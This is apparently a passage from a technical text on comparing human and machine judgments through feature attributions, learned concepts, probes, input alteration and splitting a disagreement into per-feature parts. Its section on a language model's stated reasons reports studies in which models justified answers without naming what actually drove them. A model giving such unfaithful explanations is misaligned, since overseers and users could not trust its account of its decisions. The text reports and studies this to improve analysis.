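LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, resembles policy capturing, but applied to a model instead of a person. The software makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most. It gives the fitted weights as the explanation. In the example with two interacting features, there are only four possible copies. If the unaltered copy counts fully, each copy with one change counts half, and the copy with both changes counts a quarter, then LIME gives creatinine 30 points and urea 20. Other rules for closeness would give other answers. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular way of counting the copies makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values.

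An even simpler method is a counterfactual change, in which the analyst resets one feature, leaves the rest alone and reruns the model. Setting creatinine to normal would lower the patient's estimate from 50% to 10%, and setting urea to normal instead would lower it to 20%. The two reductions add up to 70 points, more than the 40 to be explained, because each change on its own removes the extra risk that comes from having both values high.

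| Method, for the same model and patient | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, compared with normal values | 25 | 15 |
| Shapley, compared with high creatinine and normal urea | 0 | 30 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 30 | 20 |
| Resetting one value to normal | 40 | 30 |

Now suppose that a physician follows exactly the same rule as the model. An analyst asks how much the physician's estimate would change if each value in turn were normal, and the physician answers 40 points and 30 points. The model's Shapley values for the same features are 25 and 15, so the physician seems to rely on both much more heavily than the model does, but the difference comes entirely from the methods used to measure reliance.

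People often read Shapley values as the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. This doesn't follow. Suppose a model's only feature is leukocyte count, and its risk estimate falls steadily from 40% to 0% as the count rises, with an average of 20%. A patient whose estimate is 20% gets a Shapley value of zero, yet any change in the count would change the estimate.

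Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that share two properties of SHAP: the contributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, and a feature that does not interact with others must get the contribution it would get alone. If the models can be about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, then for any contribution and any behaviour near the patient's value, some model has both. Knowing the contribution alone therefore does not guarantee a better-than-chance prediction of how the output would respond to a change in that value.

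Attributions might be more reliable on real models than in the worst case, so the team also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. They changed each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the attributions had predicted how the output would respond. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. SHAP fails partly because it describes how a patient differs from the baseline, and that description can be right but still be a poor guide to what would happen if a value changed. For example, unusually low creatinine makes a negative contribution to a patient's estimate, though raising it would still raise the estimate.

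### Conflicts between methods in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

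The team then compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network that predicted the risk category of criminal defendants from seven features in the COMPAS dataset, which comes from a tool for predicting reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. But the methods could also agree. On images, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both used the same large regions as features.

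In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons participants gave were that one method was inherently better, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer. Another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is especially risky when the aim is to explain a disagreement, because an analyst who picks the attribution closest to medical common sense will make the model seem more like the physician than it may be.

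Attribution methods can agree because the model was trained to make them agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks with a penalty for conflict between two attribution methods. On housing data, two other methods then agreed on which of any two features mattered more 79% of the time, up from 56%. The models lost some accuracy, and the team notes that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable. This training also would not help explain a model already in use, since it produces a different model.

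### Equally accurate models

Even a perfect attribution describes only the model it came from. Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The many small trees that fitted a single Texas magistrate's decisions almost equally well formed one such set. Rashomon sets also occur among models that make the predictions themselves.

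Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. For each test case on which all five models predicted the same class, the study compared the SHAP values of all ten possible pairs of models. The 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 sets of five explanations, so they are far from independent.

At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of pairs, and 8.0% of pairs had none of the three in common. The paper gives these percentages for 20 datasets, but the total of 93,510 for 24. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high risk, the main feature was prior convictions in XGBoost, one of the tree models, and age in the logistic regression.

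The 76.8% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes pairs in which two features of almost equal importance swapped third and fourth place. Predicting the same class is also a loose standard of agreement. Two models that put a defendant's risk at 51% and 99% would both predict "high", but the outputs to be explained are different. The models also differed slightly in accuracy, with the logistic regression averaging 79.2% and the tree models between 81.8% and 82.7%.

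Thackshanaramana attributes most of the disagreement to the type of model. The feature rankings of two tree models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model and the logistic regression. But the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. If this was the conditional version of TreeSHAP, some of the gap would come from how the two algorithms treat correlated features. As a check, the study applied LIME to every model on five of the datasets and found a gap of only 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which smooth over differences between models, but we would also expect a smaller gap if the two SHAP algorithms had caused part of the SHAP gap.

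A further experiment kept the training data the same and found that XGBoost models with different random seeds gave identical rankings. This is weak evidence that retraining is harmless, since XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings and may have produced the same model each time. Neural networks were less consistent, and in 34.4% of comparisons between two of them, the correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly found that image models with different random starting weights often had markedly different attributions, even when they predicted the same class. Requiring the models to be more accurate barely changed how similar their attributions were.

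The existence of other models does not change what the hospital's model relied on for patient 664's estimate, but it can weaken advice based on that model. Suppose someone tells the physician to pay more attention to total protein because the model does. If an equally accurate model relies on platelets instead, as the physician did, the advice depends on little more than which model the hospital chose.

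### Checking an attribution

The most direct check is to change a feature and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying for questions about how a particular model behaves. Trying 20 values for each of the Düsseldorf model's 27 features would take 540 runs per patient. Trying 20 values of each feature in every possible pair would take about 140,000 runs, which is still practical for many models and would reveal interactions like the one between creatinine and urea. The test should use values that real patients have and change strongly correlated features together. Otherwise, it will mostly show the model's output for unrealistic patients.

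Using several attribution methods is a useful second check if they share a baseline and treat correlated features the same way. If they still conflict, it is better to work out what each method measures than to go with the majority, since three methods with the same flaw would outnumber one without it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that explanations should differ when two models work differently and match when they work the same way. Shapley values fail the first requirement for the two invented models that both gave creatinine 25 points and urea 15.

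Neither check can show whether another model would have relied on different features. To find out, the analyst has to refit the model with new random seeds and on resampled patients, preferably try a different type of model too, and repeat the comparison with the physician each time. A difference that appears in 19 of 20 refitted models deserves more attention than one that appears in 11.

Thackshanaramana scores a single case by the average correlation between the feature rankings of several models that make the same prediction. When the score across four models was above 0.7, their explanations agreed with a fifth model's 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same datasets as these results, so they may work less well on other data. A high score shows only that the models agree with one another, and they could all have learned the same mistake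 from the same records.

Few of these checks are practical with a physician, but the analyst can make the comparison fairer by testing the model the same way as the physician. If the physician has judged 80 charts, the analyst can run the model on the same 80 and fit the same kind of equation to its outputs. This discards some of what the analyst could learn about the model, including most interactions, but the choice of method then affects both sides in a similar way. The physician's weights remain as uncertain as before. If the physician's weight on urea could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 5, a model's weight of 4 is no evidence that the two differ.

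## Finding comparable features in text and images

The transplant physician and the model received the same named laboratory values, but a person and a model judging an image or a piece of writing have no such list in common. A neural network receives a mammogram as millions of pixels, and a language model receives an essay as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attribution method can assign each pixel or token a share of the output, but radiologists do not reason about single pixels, and a teacher who found an essay poorly argued will not recognise that complaint in the shares of individual words. A heatmap of the image helps only partly, because it shows where the network found its evidence but not which property of that spot it used. The network and a radiologist can rely on the same spot while one responds to its outline and the other to its brightness.

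To compare a model's judgments with a person's, an analyst first needs a set of features that can describe both. Experts can write the set, a language model can score texts on a long list of attributes, or the analyst can extract concepts from a network's internal activity. The analyst can also do without named features and alter the input to see whose judgment changes.

### Attributes defined by experts

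For their study of the European Court of Human Rights, Weller and Barkett took their 45 features from the case law on fair trials and grouped them into nine families, including delay, legal counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. They then gave ten language models a structured profile of each case and asked for a decision. Fitting the same kind of equation to each model's decisions produced a list of weights to set beside the court's. To compare two lists, a and b, they used cosine similarity:

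cos θ = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity between two sets of weights is 1 when they are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It can be misleadingly high. If a court gave delay a weight of 3 and missing counsel a weight of 1, and a model did the reverse, their similarity would still be 0.6, even though they disagree about which feature matters more.

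The models' scores ranged from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini), and four of the ten scored near or below zero. Models with weights closer to the court's reproduced more of its decisions, with a correlation of 0.85 across the ten models and three sets of instructions.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the court knew the whole case and the models had only the profile. If the coding missed that an applicant had no lawyer, the court still knew it, so coding errors distort the court's fitted weights more than the models'. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had no part in the coding, scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.4-mini, which did the coding and came closest to the court. Doing the coding therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4-mini's result.

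In a second study, Weller and Barkett compared five language models with a German credit dataset, which they treat as a record of a bank's past decisions. Its 20 features were already named, so nobody had to code them. The similarities ran from −0.25 to 0.06. Erratic answers can't explain such low figures, because the equation fitted to each model's decisions ranked an approved application above a rejected one at least 90% of the time. The bank's policy gave a feature combining sex and marital status about as much weight as length of employment. On average, the models relied less than the bank did on that feature and on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. A list of features written by experts can therefore expose a questionable habit in human decisions, but only if the list includes the relevant feature.

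### Attributes scored by a language model

Coding texts by hand is slow, and a language model can code far more attributes than a team of experts could. Language models are commonly used as judges that pick the better of two answers to a question. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 such judges using 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge picked a winner and, in separate queries, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The judges saw every pair in both orders because some judges favour an answer for its position.

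Cao and colleagues call the attribute judgments "perception" and the weights that turn them into a choice of winner "prioritization". They estimated the weights by fitting a logistic equation to each judge's choices. To check that the weights were stable, they fitted them on separate halves of the data, and the split-half reliability ranged from 0.911 to 0.986. The weights of two different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609, so the judges' priorities differ by much more than estimation error would produce.

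Nineteen judges compared two answers about home workouts and split 8 to 11 over the winner. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight found the first more insightful. The two groups seem to have seen the same qualities but valued them differently. Across the collection, two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute judgments, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner.

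These averages leave out two judges with severe position bias and every attribute on which either judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, so they exclude many close calls. Agreement also varied widely between attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0%, where chance would give 50%. All three were among the most heavily weighted attributes. Some disagreements that look like a difference in priorities may be about which answer is correct.

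Cao and colleagues tried to rule this out by fitting every judge's weights to one shared set of attribute judgments. The weights still differed, with an average correlation of 0.575, but this does not fully separate the two explanations. If a judge assesses correctness differently from the shared scores, its choices will follow those scores less closely, so the equation will give correctness a smaller weight. Similarly, an analyst who used a language model's ratings of "clarity" would underestimate how much a teacher cares about clarity if the teacher assessed it differently from the model.

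In the study, seven human raters compared 23 pairs of answers. The team had chosen 21 of these pairs because models disagreed about them. On those 21, the raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time. The models showed a similar pattern, but 23 pairs are far too few to estimate how much weight any person gives each of the 87 attributes.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the method could work with people. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments but refitted the weights to predict reference labels drawn from human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark criteria. On new pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, so some of the disagreement came from the weights. For the four judges tested with fewer labels, 256 from each source gave between about half and five sixths of the full improvement. A teacher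 might realistically have graded that many essays.

### Concepts learned from a network's activity

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything to a person, because the network spreads one concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle them. It approximates the list of activations, x, as

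x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, and fᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present in this case. Training adjusts the patterns to make the approximation close while keeping nearly all the fᵢ at zero for any one input. The autoencoder may learn thousands of patterns but should need only a few for each image, much as a cook uses a few ingredients from a full larder. Nobody tells it which concepts to find. Researchers name a pattern afterwards by looking at the inputs in which it is strongest.

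*Mammo-SAE* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that reads mammograms, turning 2,048 activations for each image patch into 16,384 candidate concepts. The dataset marks masses and suspicious calcifications, both terms that radiologists use. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the network's ability to detect either finding fell by less than 2%, so the concepts preserved most of what it needed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) studied several other medical image models and recovered 87.8% of their performance on downstream tasks using only ten concepts. A separate language model checked whether each concept had a single meaning.

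A radiologist can review ten concepts, but ten concepts don't reproduce all of the network's performance, and a disagreement may depend on what they leave out. The concepts' names may also be wrong. A pattern labelled "dense tissue" might respond to a type of scanner that a hospital uses for women with dense breasts, and a language model shown only the strongest examples could easily approve the label. A learned vocabulary describes only the network at first, so to compare the network with a radiologist, an analyst would still need the radiologist to rate images for the same concepts, or to judge pairs of images that differ in one of them.

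### Information represented and information used

Even a correctly named concept may have no influence on the model's answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) splits the model's side of Brunswik's lens model into two steps. The model first encodes a text's features in its activations and then turns those activations into an answer, and a feature encoded in the first step may play no part in the second.

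To measure what the activations contain, Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the truth about a text from the model's activations. One test used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half by real guests and half by people whom researchers had paid to invent a stay. Six language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged which reviews were genuine. Laubrock tested each model before and after post-training, the training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

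Given one genuine and one fake review, the probes scored the genuine one higher about 96% to 98% of the time, while the models' own answers did so only 50% to 73% of the time. These percentages are converted from the sensitivity scores that Laubrock reports. After post-training, the models for which Laubrock fitted weights treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail were almost unrelated to whether a review was genuine. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative of the 15 features tested. Fake reviews used more of these pronouns (the correlation with being genuine was −0.33).

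Suppose a hotel manager rejects a review because it uses "I" and "my" in every line, while the model accepts it. The fitted weights show that the model's answers did not vary with pronoun use, but an analyst who looked only at the activations would find information about pronouns and might conclude that the model had taken them into account.

Laubrock considers the review results less conclusive than the rest of the study, partly because post-training changed the answers only slightly and in different directions. One model's success rate fell from about 62% to 52%, and another's rose from about 52% to 64%. The probes did find the information in the activations, but a classifier that used only word frequencies did almost as well, so the probes may have picked up ordinary word choice.

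Negated statements are a cleaner example. Before post-training, probes could perfectly separate true statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" from false ones in all six models. Yet the answers of one model, Apertus 1.5, favoured the true statement in only about 27% of true–false pairs, worse than guessing. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the figure rose to almost 100%. The probes were perfect both before and after fine-tuning, so the information was already in the model, and the training changed how its answers used it.

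An analyst who wants to include a learned concept in a feature contrast should therefore change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Laubrock did this by shifting the activations from the pattern typical of fake reviews towards the pattern typical of genuine ones. In the two models tested, this moved the answer no more than shifts in arbitrary directions did. Laubrock applied the shift only at the last position before the answer, so the test could have missed an influence that took effect earlier. Still, the result does not support the idea that the models used what the probes had found to produce their answers.

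### Altering the input

Changing the image itself lets a person take the same test as the model. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, did this with mammograms. They applied a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and leaves the broad areas of light and dark, at nine strengths from none to severe. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams, with a random strength for each exam. They saw each exam only once so that they could not remember a sharper version. Five neural networks judged every exam at every strength.

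As each radiologist had seen only one version of each exam, the team used a statistical model to separate the effect of the filter from everything else:

P(reader says "malignant") = σ(b_g + μₙ + γ_{s,g} + ν_{r,g})

Here σ is the logistic function, b_g is the baseline for lesion type g, μₙ accounts for differences between exams, and ν_{r,g} accounts for reader r's habits in judging that type of lesion. The main quantity of interest is γ_{s,g}, the effect of filter strength s on lesion type g.

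For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), filtering made both the radiologists and the networks less confident and less accurate. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, filtering affected the networks but had almost no effect on the radiologists. For these lesions, the networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists did not need. In some exams, radiologists had marked the most suspicious regions, and much of the detail that only the networks used lay outside those regions.

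A network could also fail on blurred images because it had never seen any. Makino and colleagues therefore trained further networks on filtered images, and these distinguished malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about equally well at every filter strength. The original networks depended on fine detail that the task did not require. It remains unclear how much of their failure came from losing useful detail and how much from the unfamiliar look of the images.

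The 2020 preprint by Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues also claimed that radiologists and networks used different detail to assess microcalcifications, because their performance declined in different ways as the filter grew stronger. The published version calls this inconclusive. It keeps the finding on soft tissue lesions, although the preprint reports that only 30 of the malignant cases were of that type. The networks are also several years old, so the result is better evidence that the method works than of how current systems behave.

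*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a more recent study, covers part of the image instead of blurring it. It examines systems that take both images and text, and includes two human readers for comparison. The readers agreed with each other on 81% of the original X-rays, on 69% when a mask covered the target area and on 85% when a mask covered a corner. The corner result suggests that the readers diverged because they lost the relevant part of the image, not just because a mask was present. There were only 100 X-rays with each type of mask, so the 69% could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. If a system gives the same answer with the target covered, as the title suggests can happen, it did not need the finding that a radiologist would point to. It may have relied on the wording of the question or on how common the condition is.

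### A language model's stated reasons

Asking a language model for its reasons is not a reliable way to find comparable features, even though the reasons will already be in the vocabulary of a teacher or a judge. Weller and Barkett cite two studies from 2023 that found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from what drives its answer. In one, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions for which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern, much as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

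Those models are now old, but some experiments from 2026 also give reason for caution. Weller and Barkett described the court's priorities to each model in words, calling features strong, moderate or weak indicators. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. When they did the same with the bank's priorities, no model got above 0.21, so a model can be given a list of priorities and still not follow it. Telling models how their weighting of features differed from the court's and asking them to correct the difference was even less reliable. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal but made Grok 4.1 Fast, which had been close to the court, much worse. After similar feedback in the credit study, Grok approved 99.5% of applicants, up from 37.5%.

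Cao and colleagues found a similar result with rubrics. They told judges to use the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels. One judge, Qwen3.5-4B, then agreed with the labels more often, but its fitted weights moved further from the weights that best predicted the labels. Someone who read the rubric and saw the higher agreement would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the judge decided.

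These experiments test whether models follow stated criteria, which is slightly different from testing whether they report their own criteria truthfully. But the results make it hard to justify relying on a model's stated reasons instead of measuring which features it used. Language models also learn from human writing, so their reasons may sound like a teacher's even when their grades depend on something else. Comparing their reasons with the teacher's would then make the two seem more alike than they are.

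Stated reasons are more useful as suggestions for what to test. If a model's stated reason for marking an essay down is weak evidence, an analyst can strengthen the evidence, leave the rest alone and ask for a new grade. The analyst should also change things missing from the stated reason, such as the essay's length or the student's name, since Turpin and colleagues found the influence of option A only because they had introduced it themselves.

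### Differences that a chosen vocabulary hides

A feature that is too broad can hide a real difference. Suppose a teacher adds two points to an essay for citing statistics, and a model adds two points for quoting a text, but the analyst's list has only the feature "uses evidence". If half the essays with evidence cite statistics and the other half quote texts, the fitted weight on "uses evidence" will be one point for both the teacher and the model. Comparing the weights will show no difference, although the two disagree by two points on every essay that contains evidence.

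Grouping cases too broadly can also hide differences between people and models. When Makino and colleagues combined microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions, the radiologists and the networks seemed about equally sensitive to the filter. A difference appeared only when they analysed the two types separately, which they knew to do because radiologists diagnose them differently. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

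The list may also lack the feature that matters. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges had both judged at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence of different priorities, which is plausible, but the judges might also have differed on an attribute the comparison left out, or on a quality that none of the 87 attributes describes. They could also have agreed that one answer was clearer but not on how much clearer.

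Vocabularies written by people are especially likely to miss features that only the model uses. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows how a human point of view can bias the interpretation of such comparisons. If Makino and colleagues had compared radiologists and networks only on the standard types of lesion, they would have had no word for fine detail outside the suspicious regions. A vocabulary learned from the network may instead lack a word for something that only the radiologist notices.

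An analyst can detect a gap in the vocabulary by checking how well it predicts each side's judgments on new cases. In the credit study, the 20 features predicted the language models' decisions much better than the bank's, so whatever the reason, a contrast in those features describes the models more fully than the bank. The analyst can then read the cases that the equation gets most wrong, as Manchanda and colleagues did with the bail decisions, and look for something those cases share. With the essays, the analyst would soon find from the largest errors that the teacher gave unexpectedly high grades to essays with statistics and the model gave them to essays with quotations. The analyst could then split "uses evidence" into two features.

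## Splitting a disagreement into feature contributions

Once the model and the person have a common list of features, an analyst can divide the gap between their estimates into one part per feature. This is easiest when both policies are weighted sums.

### One patient

Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to visit every patient whose risk of returning within a month is at least 30%. A model and a physician both estimate that risk. They agree on 20% for a reference patient who is 75, lives alone, has had one admission in the past year and has a normal laboratory result. They disagree about a patient who is 65, lives with his daughter, has had three admissions and has a laboratory result one step above normal. The model estimates his risk at 38% and the physician estimates it at 15%, so he would get a visit only if the hospital used the model's estimate.

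Let dᵢ be the patient's deviation from the reference patient on feature i, wᵢ the model's weight on that feature, and bᵢ the weight fitted to the physician's past decisions. The model's estimate M and the physician's judgment J are then

M = M₀ + Σ wᵢdᵢ

J = J₀ + Σ bᵢdᵢ + e

where M₀ and J₀ are the two estimates for the reference patient and e is the physician's inconsistency. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

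M − J = (M₀ − J₀) + Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ)dᵢ − e

The difference at the baseline is zero here, because both start from 20%. The table shows the rest, in percentage points.

| | Deviation | Model's weight | Physician's weight | Model's contribution | Physician's contribution | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions | +2 | 8 | 3 | +16 | +6 | 10 |
| Age (decades) | −1 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −6 | 3 |
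| Laboratory result | +1 | 5 | 5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Living alone | −1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| Inconsistency | | | | | −3 | 3 |
| Total | | | | +18 | −5 | 23 |

The physician's fitted weights imply an estimate of 18%, and the remaining 3 points are due to inconsistency. The model gives no weight to living alone because its data do not include it.

The laboratory result contributes nothing to the disagreement, although it makes the second-largest contribution to the model's estimate and would stand out on a heatmap. The physician gives age twice the weight the model does, but age contributes little to the disagreement because the patient is only ten years younger than the reference patient. If the age gap were 30 years, age would account for 9 points of the disagreement.

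### From the estimate to the decision

The physician's estimate would have to rise from 15% to 30% to reach the threshold for a visit. Adopting the model's weight on prior admissions would raise it to 25%, adopting the model's weight on age would raise it to 18%, and ignoring whether the patient lives alone would raise it to 22%. None of these changes is enough on its own. Even starting from the 18% that the physician's usual policy implies, the best single change gives only 28%.

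A message that named only the largest difference ("the model gives more weight to prior admissions") would therefore leave the two decisions opposed even if the physician fully accepted it. Adopting the model's weights for both prior admissions and living alone would bring the physician's estimate to 32%, enough for the decisions to agree. The change to prior admissions is necessary, because adopting all the other weights and removing the inconsistency would bring the estimate to only 28%.

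If the model instead used the physician's weight on prior admissions, its estimate would fall from 38% to 28%, below the 30% threshold, and its decision would reverse. The same 10-point change would not reverse the physician's decision, because the physician's estimate is farther from the threshold. Which feature "made the difference" therefore depends on whether the model or the physician changes.

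The physician might reasonably object that the model lacks the information about the daughter. That information is relevant, but adding it to the model with the physician's weight of 7 lowers the estimate only to 31%, which is still high enough for the model to recommend a visit.

This calculation assumes that the model's other weights would stay the same. If people who live alone tend to have more admissions, some of the model's weight on prior admissions may reflect living alone, and retraining with the new feature would reduce that weight. A reduction from 8 to 7 would lower the estimate from 31% to 29% and reverse the decision. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the hospital would need to retrain the model to find out which side the estimate would fall on.

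### The baseline and the remainder

The size of each part depends on the reference patient. Suppose the analyst had chosen one who lives with someone but is otherwise the same. The model's estimate for the reference patient is still 20%, but the physician's is 13%. The actual patient no longer differs from the reference on living alone, so that feature contributes nothing to the gap, and its 7 points become a difference at the baseline. The physician would learn that they generally estimate lower risks than the model, rather than that they took the daughter into account. Both descriptions are correct, but the one about the daughter is more useful for this patient.

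The total gap of 23 points is just 38 minus 15, but its division among the features is only as reliable as the fitted weights. If the physician's weight on prior admissions has a standard error of 2, that feature's part of the gap has a standard error of 4, because multiplying the weight by the deviation doubles the error. The 10 points attributed to prior admissions could then plausibly be anything from about 2 to 18.

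Because the total is fixed, an error in one part must produce an opposite error elsewhere. If the physician's real weight on prior admissions is 4 and the other weights are right, that feature accounts for 8 points and inconsistency for 5. The remainder labeled inconsistency in the table may therefore include errors in the weights, along with anything the physician noticed that nobody recorded. Whether the remainder needs explaining depends on its usual size. If the physician's estimates typically differ from the fitted policy by about 5 points, a remainder of 3 needs no explanation, but a remainder of 20 would be a good reason to ask what the physician saw.

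### Features in combination

When the policies are not weighted sums, Shapley values can take the place of the weights. The analyst calculates them for the model and for whatever equation or tree fits the physician, using the same baseline and the same treatment of correlated features for both. The split becomes

M − J = (M₀ − J₀) + Σ [φᵢ(M) − φᵢ(J)] − e

where φᵢ(M) and φᵢ(J) are feature i's Shapley values for the model and for the physician's fitted policy. The parts add up because each side's Shapley values add up to its own distance from its baseline estimate. For weighted sums and a single reference patient, this formula would reproduce the table above.

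Splitting a disagreement into feature contributions can mislead when features interact. The model used earlier to introduce Shapley values estimates a risk of 10% when creatinine and urea are both normal or only urea is high, 20% when only creatinine is high, and 50% when both are high. Suppose a physician also starts from 10%, adds 20 percentage points for high creatinine, and ignores urea. When both are high, the physician estimates 30%, 20 points below the model's estimate.

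| Method of splitting the 20 points | Creatinine | Urea | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in Shapley values | +5 | +15 | Not separated |
| Each feature alone, then the combination | −10 | 0 | +30 |

For a patient with high creatinine alone, the model adds 10 points and the physician adds 20. The second row of the table shows this difference, and also shows that the model adds much more than the physician for the two features together. The Shapley split, however, suggests that the model gives high creatinine slightly more weight than the physician does. A physician who responded by giving creatinine more weight would move further from the model on patients with high creatinine alone.

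To separate the contributions of feature combinations, the analyst must know how both the model and the physician respond to them. Estimating a physician's response to every pair of features takes far more cases than estimating a weight for each feature. If the analyst fits only a weighted sum, any special concern the physician has about a particular pair will be split between the two features' weights and the unexplained remainder. The analyst may then attribute a combination to the model alone when both use it.

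### Shared features and opposite signs

Simpler comparisons count how many of the most important features the two sides share, or how many features push their estimates in opposite directions. Neither requires contributions on a common scale, which helps when the model's attributions are in percentage points and the person has only ranked the features.

For the patient who lives with his daughter, the model's three largest contributions come from prior admissions, the laboratory result and age. The physician's come from living alone, prior admissions and age. The two features on both lists, prior admissions and age, account for 13 of the 23 points of disagreement. The laboratory result is only on the model's list, but it adds nothing to the disagreement because the model and the physician both add exactly 5 points for it. It is missing from the physician's list only because the physician's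 other contributions are larger.

The physician's and the model's estimates are 23 points apart, but the number of features whose contributions have opposite signs is zero. Prior admissions and the laboratory result raise both estimates, age lowers both, and living alone affects only the physician's. Counting opposite signs can also exaggerate disagreement, since a feature that adds half a point to one estimate and takes half a point from the other is counted even though it accounts for only one point of difference.

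Cosine similarity, which Weller and Barkett used to compare courts and banks with language models, depends on the sizes of the weights but not on the patient's feature values. In the example it is 0.62 for every patient, whether or not the two estimates differ. It also changes with the units, because measuring age in years instead of decades divides both weights on age by ten. This lowers the similarity to 0.57 without changing either estimate. The feature contributions stay the same because the deviation in age becomes ten times larger.

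In a real example from Harris County, a feature that matters to both magistrates also identifies cases where they disagree. Manchanda and colleagues list the ten most important features for two magistrates. Only four features are on both lists, and age is at the top of both. Yet the models fitted to one pair of magistrates disagree on 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. A list of important features cannot show this, because a feature can matter equally to two people who draw opposite conclusions from it.

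### Agreement over many cases

Splitting the disagreement on one case can't show whether the difference is typical. The simplest summary over many cases is how often the two sides agree. For example, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) compared language models with people who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and found that the models and people made the same prediction for 83% to 87% of defendants, depending on the model and the defendants' race. An agreement rate does not show why the two sides differ on the remaining cases.

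The lens equation divides agreement into a part that the features explain and a part that they do not. Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, give it in full as

r = G R₁ R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

The approximation given earlier was only the first term. In that term, G compares the two fitted policies, and each R measures how closely an equation reproduces its own judge. The new quantity, C, is the correlation between the two equations' residuals.

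The formula follows from writing each set of judgments as a predicted part plus a remainder. If the judgments are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted part has a standard deviation of R and the remainder has one of √(1 − R²). Expanding the correlation between the two sets of judgments gives four terms, the two in the formula and two that pair one judge's predicted part with the other's remainder. The latter two are zero because least-squares fitting to the same features leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of those features.

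If a person has an R₁ of 0.8 and a linear model has the same policy (G = 1 and R₂ = 1), the second term is zero and r = 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If both sets of estimates follow bell curves and each side acts when its estimate is above its own average, they make opposite decisions in about one case in five. None of those disagreements comes from a difference in how the two weight the features.

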